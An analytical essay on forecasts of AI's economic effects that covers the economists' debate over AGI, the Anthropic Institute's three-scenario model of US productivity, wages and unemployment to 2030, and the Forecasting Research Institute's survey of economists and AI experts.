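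Economists writing about AGI usually leave this possibility out. In a 2013 exam, the economist Bryan Caplan asked PhD students to suppose that researchers had patented a perfect substitute for human labour that cost nothing to copy. In *AI and GE*, he answers that wages would fall but people as a whole would gain, because the AI would produce more and "only humans get to consume". Owners of homes or shares would do well, while people with only their labour to sell would lose. A reader at Econlib pointed out that someone who owned ten billion robots could also use them as an army to become ruler of the world's seven billion humans.

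Caplan's conclusion about human welfare depends on people keeping control of what AI produces. Property law usually ensures this for today's software. For AGI, it is an assumption about safety and politics that an economic model can't justify.

### What economists say in reply

Caplan's exam question is evidence against Byrnes, because it shows that an economist was treating AGI as an ordinary question for students more than ten years ago. Several commenters similarly argued that economics can handle AGI once somebody states the assumptions, and that the complaint is about some economists rather than economics. In the lecture *The economics of transformative AI*, an economist argues that no economic law requires technology to create jobs, and that it did so in the past because people were the bottleneck.

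Byrnes largely accepts this. He says he is criticizing the habits of mind that come from years of studying real economies, not formal models. Economists learn that certain things never happen, and then treat AGI as absurd because it would make them happen. He does not object to an economist who says that AGI would have extreme effects but isn't coming soon.

Other commenters think the disagreement is about timing, since most academics in any field doubt that superintelligence is close. Byrnes doesn't think this explains it, because people plan for the climate of 2050 and 2100, and anyone who really expected superintelligence within 50 years would treat it as one of the most important facts about the future. His own estimate in 2025 was 5 to 25 years, with a lot of uncertainty on both sides. His reply is a good argument against indifference to AGI, but someone who expects AGI in 25 years can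 still reasonably leave it out of a ten-year forecast.

Economists have also begun to take such scenarios more seriously. In *What will remain for people to do*, Daniel Susskind recalls that a group of eminent researchers dismissed them as science fiction in 2017, and describes a growing formal literature since then. Restrepo's chapter is part of a National Bureau of Economic Research conference volume on transformative AI. According to Cole's *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (2026), Korinek switched from studying financial crises to studying AI in 2015 and now leads research at Anthropic.

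The change isn't complete. An economist commenting on *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, which makes a similar complaint, called publishing academic papers on transformative AI "a nightmare". The economist said that reviewers dislike unfamiliar assumptions and that small changes to existing models are much easier to publish. If that experience is common, journals will under-represent what economists think about AGI.

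### Organisations as the limit

A stronger challenge to Byrnes comes from people who expect AI to keep improving quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reject the view of AI as "a separate species" and compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took time. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated this position in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which calls advanced AI transformative but argues that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects more than its capabilities will.

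Kapoor and colleagues place themselves between two groups. One, which includes both AI company leaders and some of the industry's fiercest critics, expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. The other treats existing professions and rules as fixed and wants technology to fit them. In medicine, the first group expects AI to cure nearly all diseases soon, while the second replies that drugs will still have to go through clinical trials, which take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the second group about the trials but ask how to make them faster, for example by testing more drugs in computer simulations.

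This is a better answer to Byrnes than the claim that AI is only a tool, because much of it would still apply to AGI. A patient's disease progresses at its own pace however clever the researcher is, and a regulator can require human approval. This answer is less convincing for ordinary office work, where AGI in Byrnes's sense could do much of the reorganising itself.

Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the comparison with normal technology is correct unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. Even then, he argues, no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He and Byrnes may therefore not disagree very much about current models, but they do disagree about what would happen after such a break and how seriously to plan for it now.

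### Testing the two views

In *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil (2026) reduces the wider argument about jobs to two disputes that evidence can inform: how fast AI will improve and spread, and how much new work it will create.

Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They have started testing whether agents can do open-ended AI research, and plan to repeat the test with newer models. In the first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. If reviewers began to accept such papers, that would weaken the researchers' case that progress on checkable tasks is little evidence of progress on open-ended ones. Byrnes's example, an agent that founds a company and runs it for years, would be a harder test.

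Researchers could also measure adoption by recording how long firms take to get results from each generation of agents, and how much they have to reorganise first. A steady fall in both as agents improve would support Byrnes's view that AGI would join a firm the way a new employee does. If much more capable agents still took years to produce results, Kapoor and colleagues would have the better argument.

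The falling price of a given AI ability is less informative than it looks, because we would expect the same of any manufactured product. It would be more informative if AI began to create its own demand, for instance if businesses run by AI agents used their earnings to rent more agents.

Jason Furman, who once ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, believes that about ten people with current AI could do most of what its staff of 35 did (*AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, 2026). Each person would do about 3.5 times as much work, without AGI. This is one person's judgement, not the result of a trial, and Furman distinguishes reproducing past work from deciding what to do next. But it suggests that AI could replace a large part of a workforce while people still direct it, a case between Byrnes's machine and his new species.

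Whether economics training causes the blind spot is also an empirical question. Byrnes relies on his conversations with economists and their writing, and critics reply that most people outside AI have the same blind spot. A fair test would compare economists with other academics, or students before and after their economics courses. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of economists and AI experts comes closer to this than either side's anecdotes do.

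To predict whether AGI would trade with people or take what they have, researchers have to study how AI systems behave and whether their developers can control them, because economic data can't show which it would do.

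## The Anthropic Institute's model with three levels of AI

Acemoglu's forecast assumes AI stays close to what it could do in 2024, while Korinek and Suh's simulations end with AI that can do everything. They also use different economic models, so it isn't obvious how much of the difference between their results comes from their assumptions about AI. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek and colleagues, September 2026) partly avoids this problem by using one model of the US economy to simulate three levels of AI up to the start of 2030.

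The Anthropic Institute, which published the paper, belongs to Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. An AI developer is therefore estimating the effects of its own kind of product, partly with its own data. Eighteen outside economists, including Acemoglu and Restrepo, commented on a draft, but Anthropic didn't ask them to endorse the conclusions. *What will our economic future look like?*, a public version of the paper, lists their unresolved criticisms. Korinek and colleagues call the three cases scenarios rather than predictions and give no probabilities for them.

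### The inputs

The model puts about 62 percent of American workers in cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office work. The rest, such as electricians and cleaners, do work that AI doesn't directly affect.

Three inputs determine how much AI raises productivity:

- *m* is the share of all work, measured by wages, that AI affects.
- *d* is the share of that work people actually do with AI. If AI can review contracts and lawyers use it for four contracts in ten, *d* is 0.4 for that task.
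- *a* is the gain each time someone uses it, as a natural logarithm. A value of 0.30 makes the work 35 percent more productive, or 26 percent cheaper.

The gain in total factor productivity is then roughly:

$$\text{TFP gain} \approx 0.6 \times m \times d \times a$$

The formula again applies Hulten's theorem, with 0.6 as the labour share. For mid-2026 it gives 0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.0025, or about 0.25 percent. The table also shows the three scenarios for 2030.

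| | *m* | *d* | *a* | TFP gain, formula | TFP gain, full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25% | |
| Modest, 2030 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Substantial, 2030 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| Extreme, 2030 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 14.4% | 13.4% |

The modest inputs are nearly the same as Acemoglu's (0.20, 0.23 and 0.27), but the gain comes by 2030 instead of over a decade.

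The formula overstates large gains because tasks are complements in the model, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so people spend a smaller share of their money on the tasks AI makes cheaper. In the substantial scenario, cheaper tasks raise TFP by 2.9 percent in the full model, and slightly faster research brings the total to 3.1 percent.

The remaining inputs mostly affect workers. In the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios, AI does the work by itself in 50, 75 and 90 percent of uses, and helps a person in the other uses. For every 100 tasks that AI automates, people get 50, 25 and 0 new ones.

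Changing occupation also gets harder in the more dramatic scenarios. In normal times, an unemployed office worker's search for a job outside the cognitive occupations is about 17 percent as effective as a search within them. Korinek and colleagues keep that figure in the modest scenario and cut it to 8 and 4 percent in the other two. They reason that managers and professionals rarely move to other kinds of work, and would find it even harder if many people tried at once. But they also assume that growing occupations advertise jobs faster in the more dramatic scenarios.

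### Where the 2026 values come from

The 0.14 for *m* comes from Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. Its researchers scored each occupation by the share of working time spent on tasks for which people already use Claude substantially at work, and tasks where Claude assists count as half. The share averages 22 percent in cognitive occupations and 1 percent in others. These figures are probably too low for AI as a whole, because they cover one company's product and the data are from late 2025.

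The 0.10 for *d* is closer to a judgement than a measurement. It starts from a Census Bureau survey in which 18 percent of firms, with about 32 percent of employment, used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Korinek and colleagues set *d* lower because firms that use AI don't use it for everything. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper based on the same survey, supports this with its finding that 57 percent of firms with AI used it in three or fewer functions. But nobody has counted what share of contracts, letters or invoices people handle with AI. If *d* were actually 0.20, the estimated gain so far would double.

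The values of *a* come from field trials, including the one in customer support, and from reports by companies that use AI heavily. The starting value is 0.30, 0.35 or 0.45, depending on the scenario. Korinek and colleagues chose cautious values. Anthropic's own estimate from Claude conversations was 1.6, which would make people about five times as fast.

Firms' use of AI has grown since those readings. In the Census survey, it rose from 17.3 percent in early November 2025 to 24.6 percent by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The October figure is slightly higher than firms had expected. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December and May, 20 to 23 percent of firms expected to be using AI within six months.

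Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) averages the latest six surveys and puts use at about 41 percent among firms with 250 or more employees and 21 to 24 percent among those with fewer than 50. Because of an executive order, the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI since 19 October, so later answers may not be comparable with earlier ones.

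Other measures are much higher. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. That figure covers customers of Ramp, a company that handles business spending, and *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) points out that a payment doesn't show whether anyone used the product. Workers also report more use than firms do. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41 percent of individuals said they used generative AI for work in November 2025, when only about 18 percent of firms had adopted AI. These figures can differ because large firms employ a disproportionate share of workers, and because some people use AI at work when their employer hasn't adopted it. All of these measures are too high to use directly as *d* in this model, because someone who asks a chatbot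 one question a week counts as a user.

### Results for 2030

The results are for the start of 2030. GDP and wages are relative to an economy without AI, which grows by 2 percent a year.

| | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
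| Wages, cognitive occupations | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages, other occupations | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The modest scenario adds less than a year's worth of ordinary growth. In the substantial scenario, growth exceeds the 4.7 percent of 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. The extreme scenario has no precedent in American history, and its unemployment rate is higher than the peak of just under 10 percent after the 2008 financial crisis.

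As in Acemoglu's estimate, extra investment makes GDP rise more than TFP. In this model, GDP rises more than twice as much. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock ends up 56 percent larger than it would be without AI.

Almost none of the extra income in that scenario goes to workers. The labour share falls by a quarter as GDP rises by a third, so total labour income is only 0.5 percent higher than it would be without AI, while capital income is 81 percent higher. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a yearly transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would restore cognitive workers' income and still leave everyone else over 20 percent better off. The transfer would be roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, and no government has ever compensated workers for new technology on that scale.

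Electricians and nursing assistants do very well, because AI can't do their work and demand for it rises as the economy gets richer. If machines could do that work too, as in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, the scarcity that raises these workers' pay would disappear.

### Capability and the other assumptions

The formula's productivity gain is 20 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, though no single input more than triples. Capability (*m* and *a*) accounts for a factor of 6.7 and adoption (*d*) for a factor of 3. If firms had the extreme scenario's AI but used it only as widely as in the modest one, the gain would be 4.8 percent instead of 14.4 percent. Because the formula always multiplies *m* by *d*, output figures can't distinguish AI that can do a lot but is rarely used from AI that can do little but is widely used.

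The share of AI use that automates work isn't in the formula, because automation and augmentation count equally towards productivity, as in the ten-person office. But it greatly affects who gets the money, because when AI takes over a task, all the wages for that task go to the owners of capital, even if the saving was small.

The published scenarios change all the assumptions at once, so they don't show how much each kind contributes. The next table separates these contributions by putting mixed inputs into the paper's equations for an economy with full employment, leaving out research. "Mild" means the modest scenario's assumptions about automation and new tasks, and "harsh" means the extreme scenario's.

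| AI (*m*, *d*, *a*) | Automation and new tasks | GDP | Average wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | Mild | +1.6% | +0.6% | 59.4% |
| Modest | Harsh | +3.5% | −0.5% | 57.7% |
| Extreme | Mild | +23.8% | +17.5% | 56.9% |
| Extreme | Harsh | +43.3% | +6.5% | 44.6% |

More capable and more widely used AI explains most of the rise in GDP. The same AI raises average wages by either 6.5 or 17.5 percent, depending on how much of the work it takes over and whether people get new tasks. The labour share falls sharply only when powerful AI is combined with harsh assumptions. GDP is 43 percent higher in the last row but 32 percent higher in the published extreme scenario, mainly because many displaced workers in the published scenario are still looking for jobs.

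Evidence for the harsh assumptions is thin. About half of the conversations on Claude's website look like automation, as does about three quarters of the use through its programming interface. The modest and substantial values come from these shares. In the Census data, 66 percent of firms with AI used it only to help workers with their tasks. These figures count different things (conversations and firms), but they suggest that current practice is far from 90 percent automation. The assumption of no new tasks is also extreme. In the United States, new tasks roughly kept pace with automation from 1947 to 1987, then appeared at about half its pace until 2017.

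Displaced workers stay unemployed longer when new jobs are harder to find. How quickly pay adjusts determines whether the damage shows up as lower wages or as lost jobs. In the extreme scenario, if wages for cognitive work adjusted immediately, they would end up 42 percent below their path without AI, and only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If wages adjusted very slowly, they would be 2.8 percent above that path, with 24 percent unemployed. The published figures assume that wages make half of the remaining adjustment each year.

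The supply of capital affects the average wage even more. With the level of AI in the extreme scenario, the average wage is 9 percent lower than without AI if investors are slow to add capital, and 30 percent higher if they can add any amount at the usual return. So whether AI raises or lowers average pay could depend on how fast people can finance and build data centres.

Korinek and colleagues also describe a case in which AI is quite useful but workers do badly. It assumes the substantial scenario's AI, scarce capital, and the extreme scenario's automation, lack of new tasks and difficult job search. GDP is 7.2 percent higher, but labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP. Compensating the cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the gain.

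Some of the outside economists doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. They shrink in the model because the elasticity is set at 0.5. When AI helps someone review contracts faster, clients buy more reviews, but only enough to absorb half of the saved labour. If the elasticity were well above one, cheaper reviews could attract so much new business that firms would need more lawyers. Published estimates range from below one to above one, so the direction of employment in these occupations is less certain than the scenarios make it look.

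### Why small effects so far fit both futures

Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau asked firms how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. According to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), 95.7 percent reported no change, 2.3 percent an increase and 2.0 percent a decrease. Most of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues had also seen no effect on jobs or productivity.

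We would expect these results even in the extreme scenario, though they seem to favour the modest one. In all three scenarios, AI does only 1.4 percent of the country's work in mid-2026 (0.14 × 0.10). Korinek and colleagues assume that *m* and *d* follow S-shaped curves, which start slowly and then steepen, while *a* rises in a straight line or stays flat. The table shows the total TFP gain at each date, calculated by putting those paths into the formula.

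| Date | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| January 2027 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| January 2028 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| January 2030 | 0.7% | 3.2% | 14.4% |

A difference of 0.1 points in 2026 would be too small to distinguish from the normal variation in national productivity growth. By early 2028, the extreme scenario is more than two points ahead of the modest one. The extreme scenario's gain then grows fivefold in two years because the formula multiplies its three inputs, all of which are rising.

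The scenarios agree about 2026 by design, because Korinek and colleagues started them all from the same data. The agreement does show that AI could have a dramatic effect later even if today's data are unremarkable. But the same data would also precede a small effect, so they give no reason to expect a dramatic one.

Adoption may give an earlier signal than productivity. In the model, the ratio of affected work done with AI to affected work done without it grows by about 26 percent a year in the modest scenario, 67 percent in the substantial one and 110 percent in the extreme one. Between November 2025 and October 2026, the ratio of firms using AI to firms not using it grew at a yearly rate of about 66 percent, nearly the same as in the substantial scenario. This is only weak evidence against the modest scenario, because a firm counts as using AI whether it uses it for one task or a hundred.

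That scenario also assumes that AI improves very slowly. The affected share of cognitive work would rise only from 22 percent in mid-2026 to about 32 percent in 2030, and the gain per task would not increase. According to Anthropic, some of the outside economists thought this scenario understated effects already visible, while others thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

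Korinek and colleagues expect it to become clearer within a year or two which scenario is happening. If productivity growth is still ordinary in early 2028, and people still do only a small share of their tasks with AI, the extreme scenario's figures for 2030 will be very hard to defend. The substantial scenario would be harder to rule out, because its gain by then is still under 1 percent.

### What the public expects

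In August 2026 the polling company Morning Consult asked 10,980 US adults what AI would be able to do, how much people would use it and how hard it would be for displaced workers to find jobs. Korinek and colleagues used the responses of the 3,259 people who answered every necessary question as inputs to their model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher in 2030 and unemployment of 4.6 percent. Respondents didn't forecast those figures themselves.

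Fifty-two percent of respondents thought that by 2030 AI would be able to run a small online business profitably with no employees, and 39 percent thought it would make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. But respondents expected people to use AI for only about 40 percent of the tasks it could do.

They also expected less of AI when asked about their own jobs. Their answers about eight tasks imply that AI will be able to do 71 percent of cognitive work by 2030, but when people in cognitive occupations were asked about their own working hours, their median answer was 27 percent. With that figure, *m* would be about 0.17, lower than in the modest scenario. People may underestimate how much of their work AI could do, or they may know about parts of their jobs that the eight tasks leave out.

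### How far the extreme scenario is from AGI

In the extreme scenario, just over half of cognitive work is still unaffected, partly because adoption is incomplete and partly because the AI is less capable than AGI. It can affect about 80 percent of cognitive work and no physical work, while AGI as Korinek and Suh define it could do all of both. Someone who expects AGI before 2030 would therefore find the scenario too cautious about capability. However, the scenario also assumes that adoption rises from 10 to 60 percent in three and a half years, which is very fast by historical standards.

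The value of 0.5 for *m* is near the top of the range in the exposure study that Acemoglu used, so even the extreme scenario depends partly on GPT-4's ratings from 2023.

The model does not include rapidly improving robots, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. Leaving them out limits the possible productivity gains. Even if AI did every cognitive task with the extreme scenario's gain of 0.80, the formula would give a TFP gain of only 30 percent (0.6 × 0.624 × 1 × 0.80). Capable robots would raise that limit, but they would also threaten the jobs that displaced office workers move into. The 34 percent rise in other workers' wages depends on robots not threatening those jobs.

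In the model, AI also does little to speed up growth through research. The model sets research spending as a share of GDP, so when AI makes the economy a third larger, the research budget also grows by a third. But new ideas take years to build up and get harder to find, and by 2030 the stock of ideas is just 0.6 percent larger than without AI. More importantly, research in the model never improves AI. Korinek and colleagues treat any such effect as already included in the value they choose for *a*.

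According to Anthropic's public version, the extreme scenario would likely need recursively self-improving AI, so the model assumes the result of that process without explaining it. Several outside economists thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. METR's estimate that AI assistance is already speeding up Anthropic's own model development also suggests this, though only for progress on well-defined tasks. Growth is much faster in GATE, which does let extra output fund better AI.

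Other omissions make the outcome for workers look better than it might be. In the model, a displaced accountant who becomes an electrician immediately earns a full electrician's wage, but in practice people who change occupation after losing a job usually take a pay cut. The model also leaves out the effect of unemployment on spending. With 12 percent of workers out of a job, shops and builders would probably lose customers and lay off staff, including in occupations that are hiring in the model.

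## The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of economists and AI experts

Cunningham argues that the listed growth forecasts range so widely mainly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, writing that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, they differ much less about what AI has done for the economy so far, how quickly people will adopt it, or how easily it can substitute for human work.

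Anton Korinek's own forecasts support this. In 2023, Korinek, Martin Baily and Erik Brynjolfsson forecast that AI would add up to 2.8 percentage points a year to growth. They assumed AI would make cognitive workers 30 percent more productive over ten years. Because cognitive work is about 60 percent of the economy, that adds 18 percent over the decade, or about 1.8 points a year, and they allowed another point a year for faster innovation. A year later, growth in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios reached 18 percent a year. A change in Korinek's views on economics is unlikely to explain a jump that large.

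But published forecasts can't settle the question, because each forecaster makes assumptions about both AI and the economy and reports the combined result. Acemoglu's forecast differs from Aghion and Bunel's by a factor of ten, though they assume much the same AI. A better test is to describe several levels of AI to the same people and ask them to forecast the economy under each. Karger and colleagues did this in a survey for the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future. They published the results in March 2026 and disagree with Cunningham.

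### Who answered

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy institutes), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments.

The survey took eight hours on average, and only 147 (3 percent) of the 4,866 economists and AI experts Karger and colleagues contacted finished it. The researchers then removed 26 who didn't meet their criteria. They had hoped to recruit 50 very prominent economists but recruited two. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave more weight to experienced and North American respondents. The weighting made little difference to most results, but it can't correct for differences they didn't measure, such as a greater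 interest in AI among people willing to spend a working day on the survey.

### Three levels of AI

Respondents read descriptions of three scenarios for AI in 2030. A capability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The table gives examples, with the economists' average probability for each scenario.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | Half of those that take an experienced person a day | Almost all of those that take five days | Better than every freelance engineer |
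| Research | Literature reviews like a capable PhD student's | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | Years of research take months or days |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Wash dishes as fast as people | Help in any home or factory |
| Average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |

In the rapid scenario, AI also outperforms paralegals, clerks and customer-service staff, and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. The scenarios describe only what AI can do, so respondents had to judge how much regulation, habit and the difficulty of fitting AI into firms would delay its use.

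The groups largely agreed about AI's future capabilities. AI experts put the combined probability of the moderate and rapid scenarios at 62 percent, economists at 61 percent, the public at 59 percent and superforecasters at 55 percent.

### What economists expect

Each person gave an unconditional forecast of what they expected, all things considered, and a conditional forecast for each scenario, assuming it came about. The table shows the economists' medians. Growth figures are yearly averages over the five years to the start of 2030 or 2050.

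| | Recent figure | 2030, unconditional | 2030, slow | 2030, moderate | 2030, rapid | 2050, unconditional | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labour productivity growth | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 61.0% | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment | 3.7% (2024) | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
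| Labour share | 55.5% | 54.3% | 55.0% | 54.0% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |

The unconditional growth forecast is about half a percentage point above most official and private forecasts for the same years, which are close to 2 percent. Even in the rapid scenario, forecast growth is below the 4.06 percent that the United States averaged between 1951 and 1973.

Participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It falls much more than unemployment rises, because people who give up looking no longer count as unemployed. Much of the fall comes from an ageing population. To isolate AI's part, Karger and colleagues compare the rapid scenario in 2050 with the slow one, where participation is 59.2 percent. In an adult population of 270 million, the difference of 4.2 percentage points is about 11 million people, which they round to 10 million.

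Economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption as the reason such capable AI would add so little growth. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned trade wars, falling immigration, and the time it takes to build power stations and data centres. Karger and colleagues report that some economists doubted a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

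The adoption forecasts show how strong this belief is. Economists estimate that in the rapid scenario generative AI would assist 24 percent of working hours in 2030 and 62 percent in 2050. These figures leave out any work AI does with nobody present, so they may understate its role. Still, they imply that people would work without AI for most of their working hours in 2030, even though it could outperform them at most tasks for the same price.

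### The rapid scenario beside the Anthropic Institute's extreme one

Growth in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario reaches 15.4 percent, nearly five times the economists' 3.3 percent. Part of the difference is that the two figures cover different periods. The 15.4 percent is for the single year before the start of 2030, when AI's effect is largest, while the economists' figure is a five-year average, and the first of those years was nearly over when the survey began.

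In the extreme scenario, AI lifts the economy 32.4 percent above its previous path by 2030. If that path was growth of 2 percent a year from 2025, the economy grows by 46 percent in five years, or 7.9 percent a year. The same calculation gives 3.6 percent a year for the Anthropic Institute's substantial scenario. The median economist therefore expects rapid AI progress to bring slightly less growth than the substantial scenario.

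Most of this gap probably comes from different assumptions about how fast people put AI to use. The extreme scenario assumes that people use AI for 60 percent of the work it affects, while the survey leaves adoption to the respondent. Capability alone would suggest the opposite gap, because the survey's rapid scenario has the more powerful AI. It includes capable robots, whereas the extreme scenario excludes physical work.

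The survey's dates may also lower the 2030 figure. The rapid scenario describes what AI can do by the end of 2030, but the growth period ends at the beginning of that year. An economist could reasonably assume that the most powerful systems arrive too late to affect growth in that period. This timing can't explain the 3.5 percent figure for 2050, which covers a period starting 14 years after the scenario's AI exists. By then the economy is 25 percent larger than in the unconditional forecast. In the extreme scenario, AI makes the economy 32 percent larger before 2030.

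### Disagreement between the groups

AI experts expect more growth than economists do from the same AI capabilities. In the rapid scenario, their median growth forecast for 2050 is 5.3 percent, compared with 4.5 for the public, 4.0 for superforecasters and 3.5 for economists. A quarter of the AI experts forecast 10 percent or more. A superforecaster who took part recalls in Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* that they expected the average participant to predict less impact, but were still "shocked by the extent of the disagreement".

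Economists gave the lowest figure of the four groups, which fits Byrnes's complaint that economics training makes it harder to picture powerful AI. But their figure could also be the lowest because they are right about bottlenecks, and every group's median is far below the growth Byrnes expects.

Economists and the public disagree far more about policy than about their forecasts. A federal job guarantee is supported by 57 percent of the public but only 14 percent of economists, who prefer retraining (72 percent). A universal basic income of $1,000 a month is supported by 48 percent of the public and 37 percent of economists, who expect it to lower labor force participation by 2 percentage points. These disagreements must be mostly about policy itself, because the two groups have similar expectations for AI and the economy.

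### Why the scenario forecasts need not add up to the overall one

If someone's forecasts are consistent, the average outcome they expect overall equals the average of their scenario forecasts, weighted by the probability of each scenario. For labour productivity growth to 2030, the economists' medians and average probabilities give:

$$0.386 \times 2.0 + 0.474 \times 2.5 + 0.140 \times 3.2 \approx 2.4$$

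But the median economist's unconditional forecast was 2.0 percent, the same as in the slow scenario. Although economists gave faster progress a 61 percent chance, they seem not to have factored it into their unconditional forecasts.

That may be unfair, because the rule applies to one person's averages, while these are medians across many people. Suppose three economists each give two scenarios equal chances:

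| | Slow AI | Fast AI | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First economist | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Second economist | 2% | 4% | 3% |
| Third economist | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| Median | 2% | 4% | 2% |

Although each economist's forecasts are consistent, combining the scenario medians gives 3 percent, while the median overall forecast is 2 percent. The two figures differ because a different economist is in the middle each time.

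A similar problem arises within one person's forecast. Someone who sees an 86 percent chance of 2 percent growth and a 14 percent chance of 10 percent growth has a median of 2 percent but an average of 3.1 percent. A small chance of a boom hardly moves the median, so an unconditional median near the historical trend doesn't show that someone thinks a boom is impossible.

For GDP growth, the same weighted sum gives 2.47 percent, almost exactly the stated 2.5. So economists didn't ignore their scenarios in every forecast. Some may still have answered the productivity question carelessly, since 2.0 percent is a round number close to the recent figure, but we can't tell from the medians alone.

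### Splitting up the disagreement

To test Cunningham's claim, Karger and colleagues measure where the spread in the forecasts comes from. They use variance, the average squared distance from the mean. For GDP growth to 2030, the calculation has four steps:

1. Each economist gave a low, middle and high forecast (the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles), once unconditionally and once for the rapid scenario. The researchers fit a bell curve to each set.
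2. They asked for only a middle forecast in the slow and moderate scenarios, so they merge these two and work out what each economist must believe about the combination. For example, someone who expects 2.5 percent growth overall, and 4 percent in a rapid scenario with a 10 percent chance, must expect (2.5 − 0.1 × 4) / 0.9, or about 2.3 percent, otherwise. A few people's answers contradicted each other, and the researchers dropped them.
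3. They pool everyone's curves into one distribution, giving each scenario the weight that economists gave it. Its standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 1.49 percentage points.
4. They split the variance into four parts, shown here as shares of the total.

| | Each economist's own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| About growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
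| About which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Most of the spread in the growth forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Even if economists knew which scenario was coming, each would still give a wide range for growth. Only the right-hand column measures disagreement between economists. In that column, the share from different expectations about growth in the same scenario is about 50 times the share from different expectations about AI.

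Karger and colleagues find the same pattern for every outcome they analysed. For participation in 2050, disagreement about what would happen within a given scenario accounts for 39.7 percent of the variance, and disagreement about which scenario will happen accounts for 0.2 percent. They conclude that experts disagree mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI and much less about the pace of progress.

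### Why disagreement about AI counts for so little

The 0.3 percent doesn't mean that economists agree about AI. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. It is small because of how the formula treats such differences:

$$\text{variance from disagreement about AI} = (\text{spread of probabilities})^2 \times (\text{growth gap between scenarios})^2$$

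The spread is the standard deviation of the probabilities that economists gave the rapid scenario, and the gap is how much faster they think the economy would grow in that scenario than otherwise. The published results imply a spread of about 8 percentage points and a gap of about 1 point of growth. Multiplying them gives 0.08 points, which is tiny compared with a standard deviation of 1.49. Expecting rapid AI makes little difference to a growth forecast if rapid AI would hardly change growth.

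Karger and colleagues explain their method with two invented forecasters who produce the opposite result. One gives the rapid scenario a 40 percent chance and expects 8 percent growth in it, while the other gives it a 10 percent chance and expects 6 percent growth. Both expect growth of 2 to 2.4 percent otherwise. In this example, disagreement about AI makes up 11 percent of the variance and disagreement about growth within scenarios only 3 percent, so Cunningham would be right. The two forecasters' probabilities are further apart than most economists' were, but the main difference from the survey is that rapid AI adds more than 5 points to growth.

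If the economists' average estimate of what rapid AI would add were above about 7 points a year, and their probabilities and everything else stayed the same, the balance would tip. The survey therefore can't explain why published forecasts range from 0.07 to 30 points, because some of those forecasters expect AGI to add far more than 7 points.

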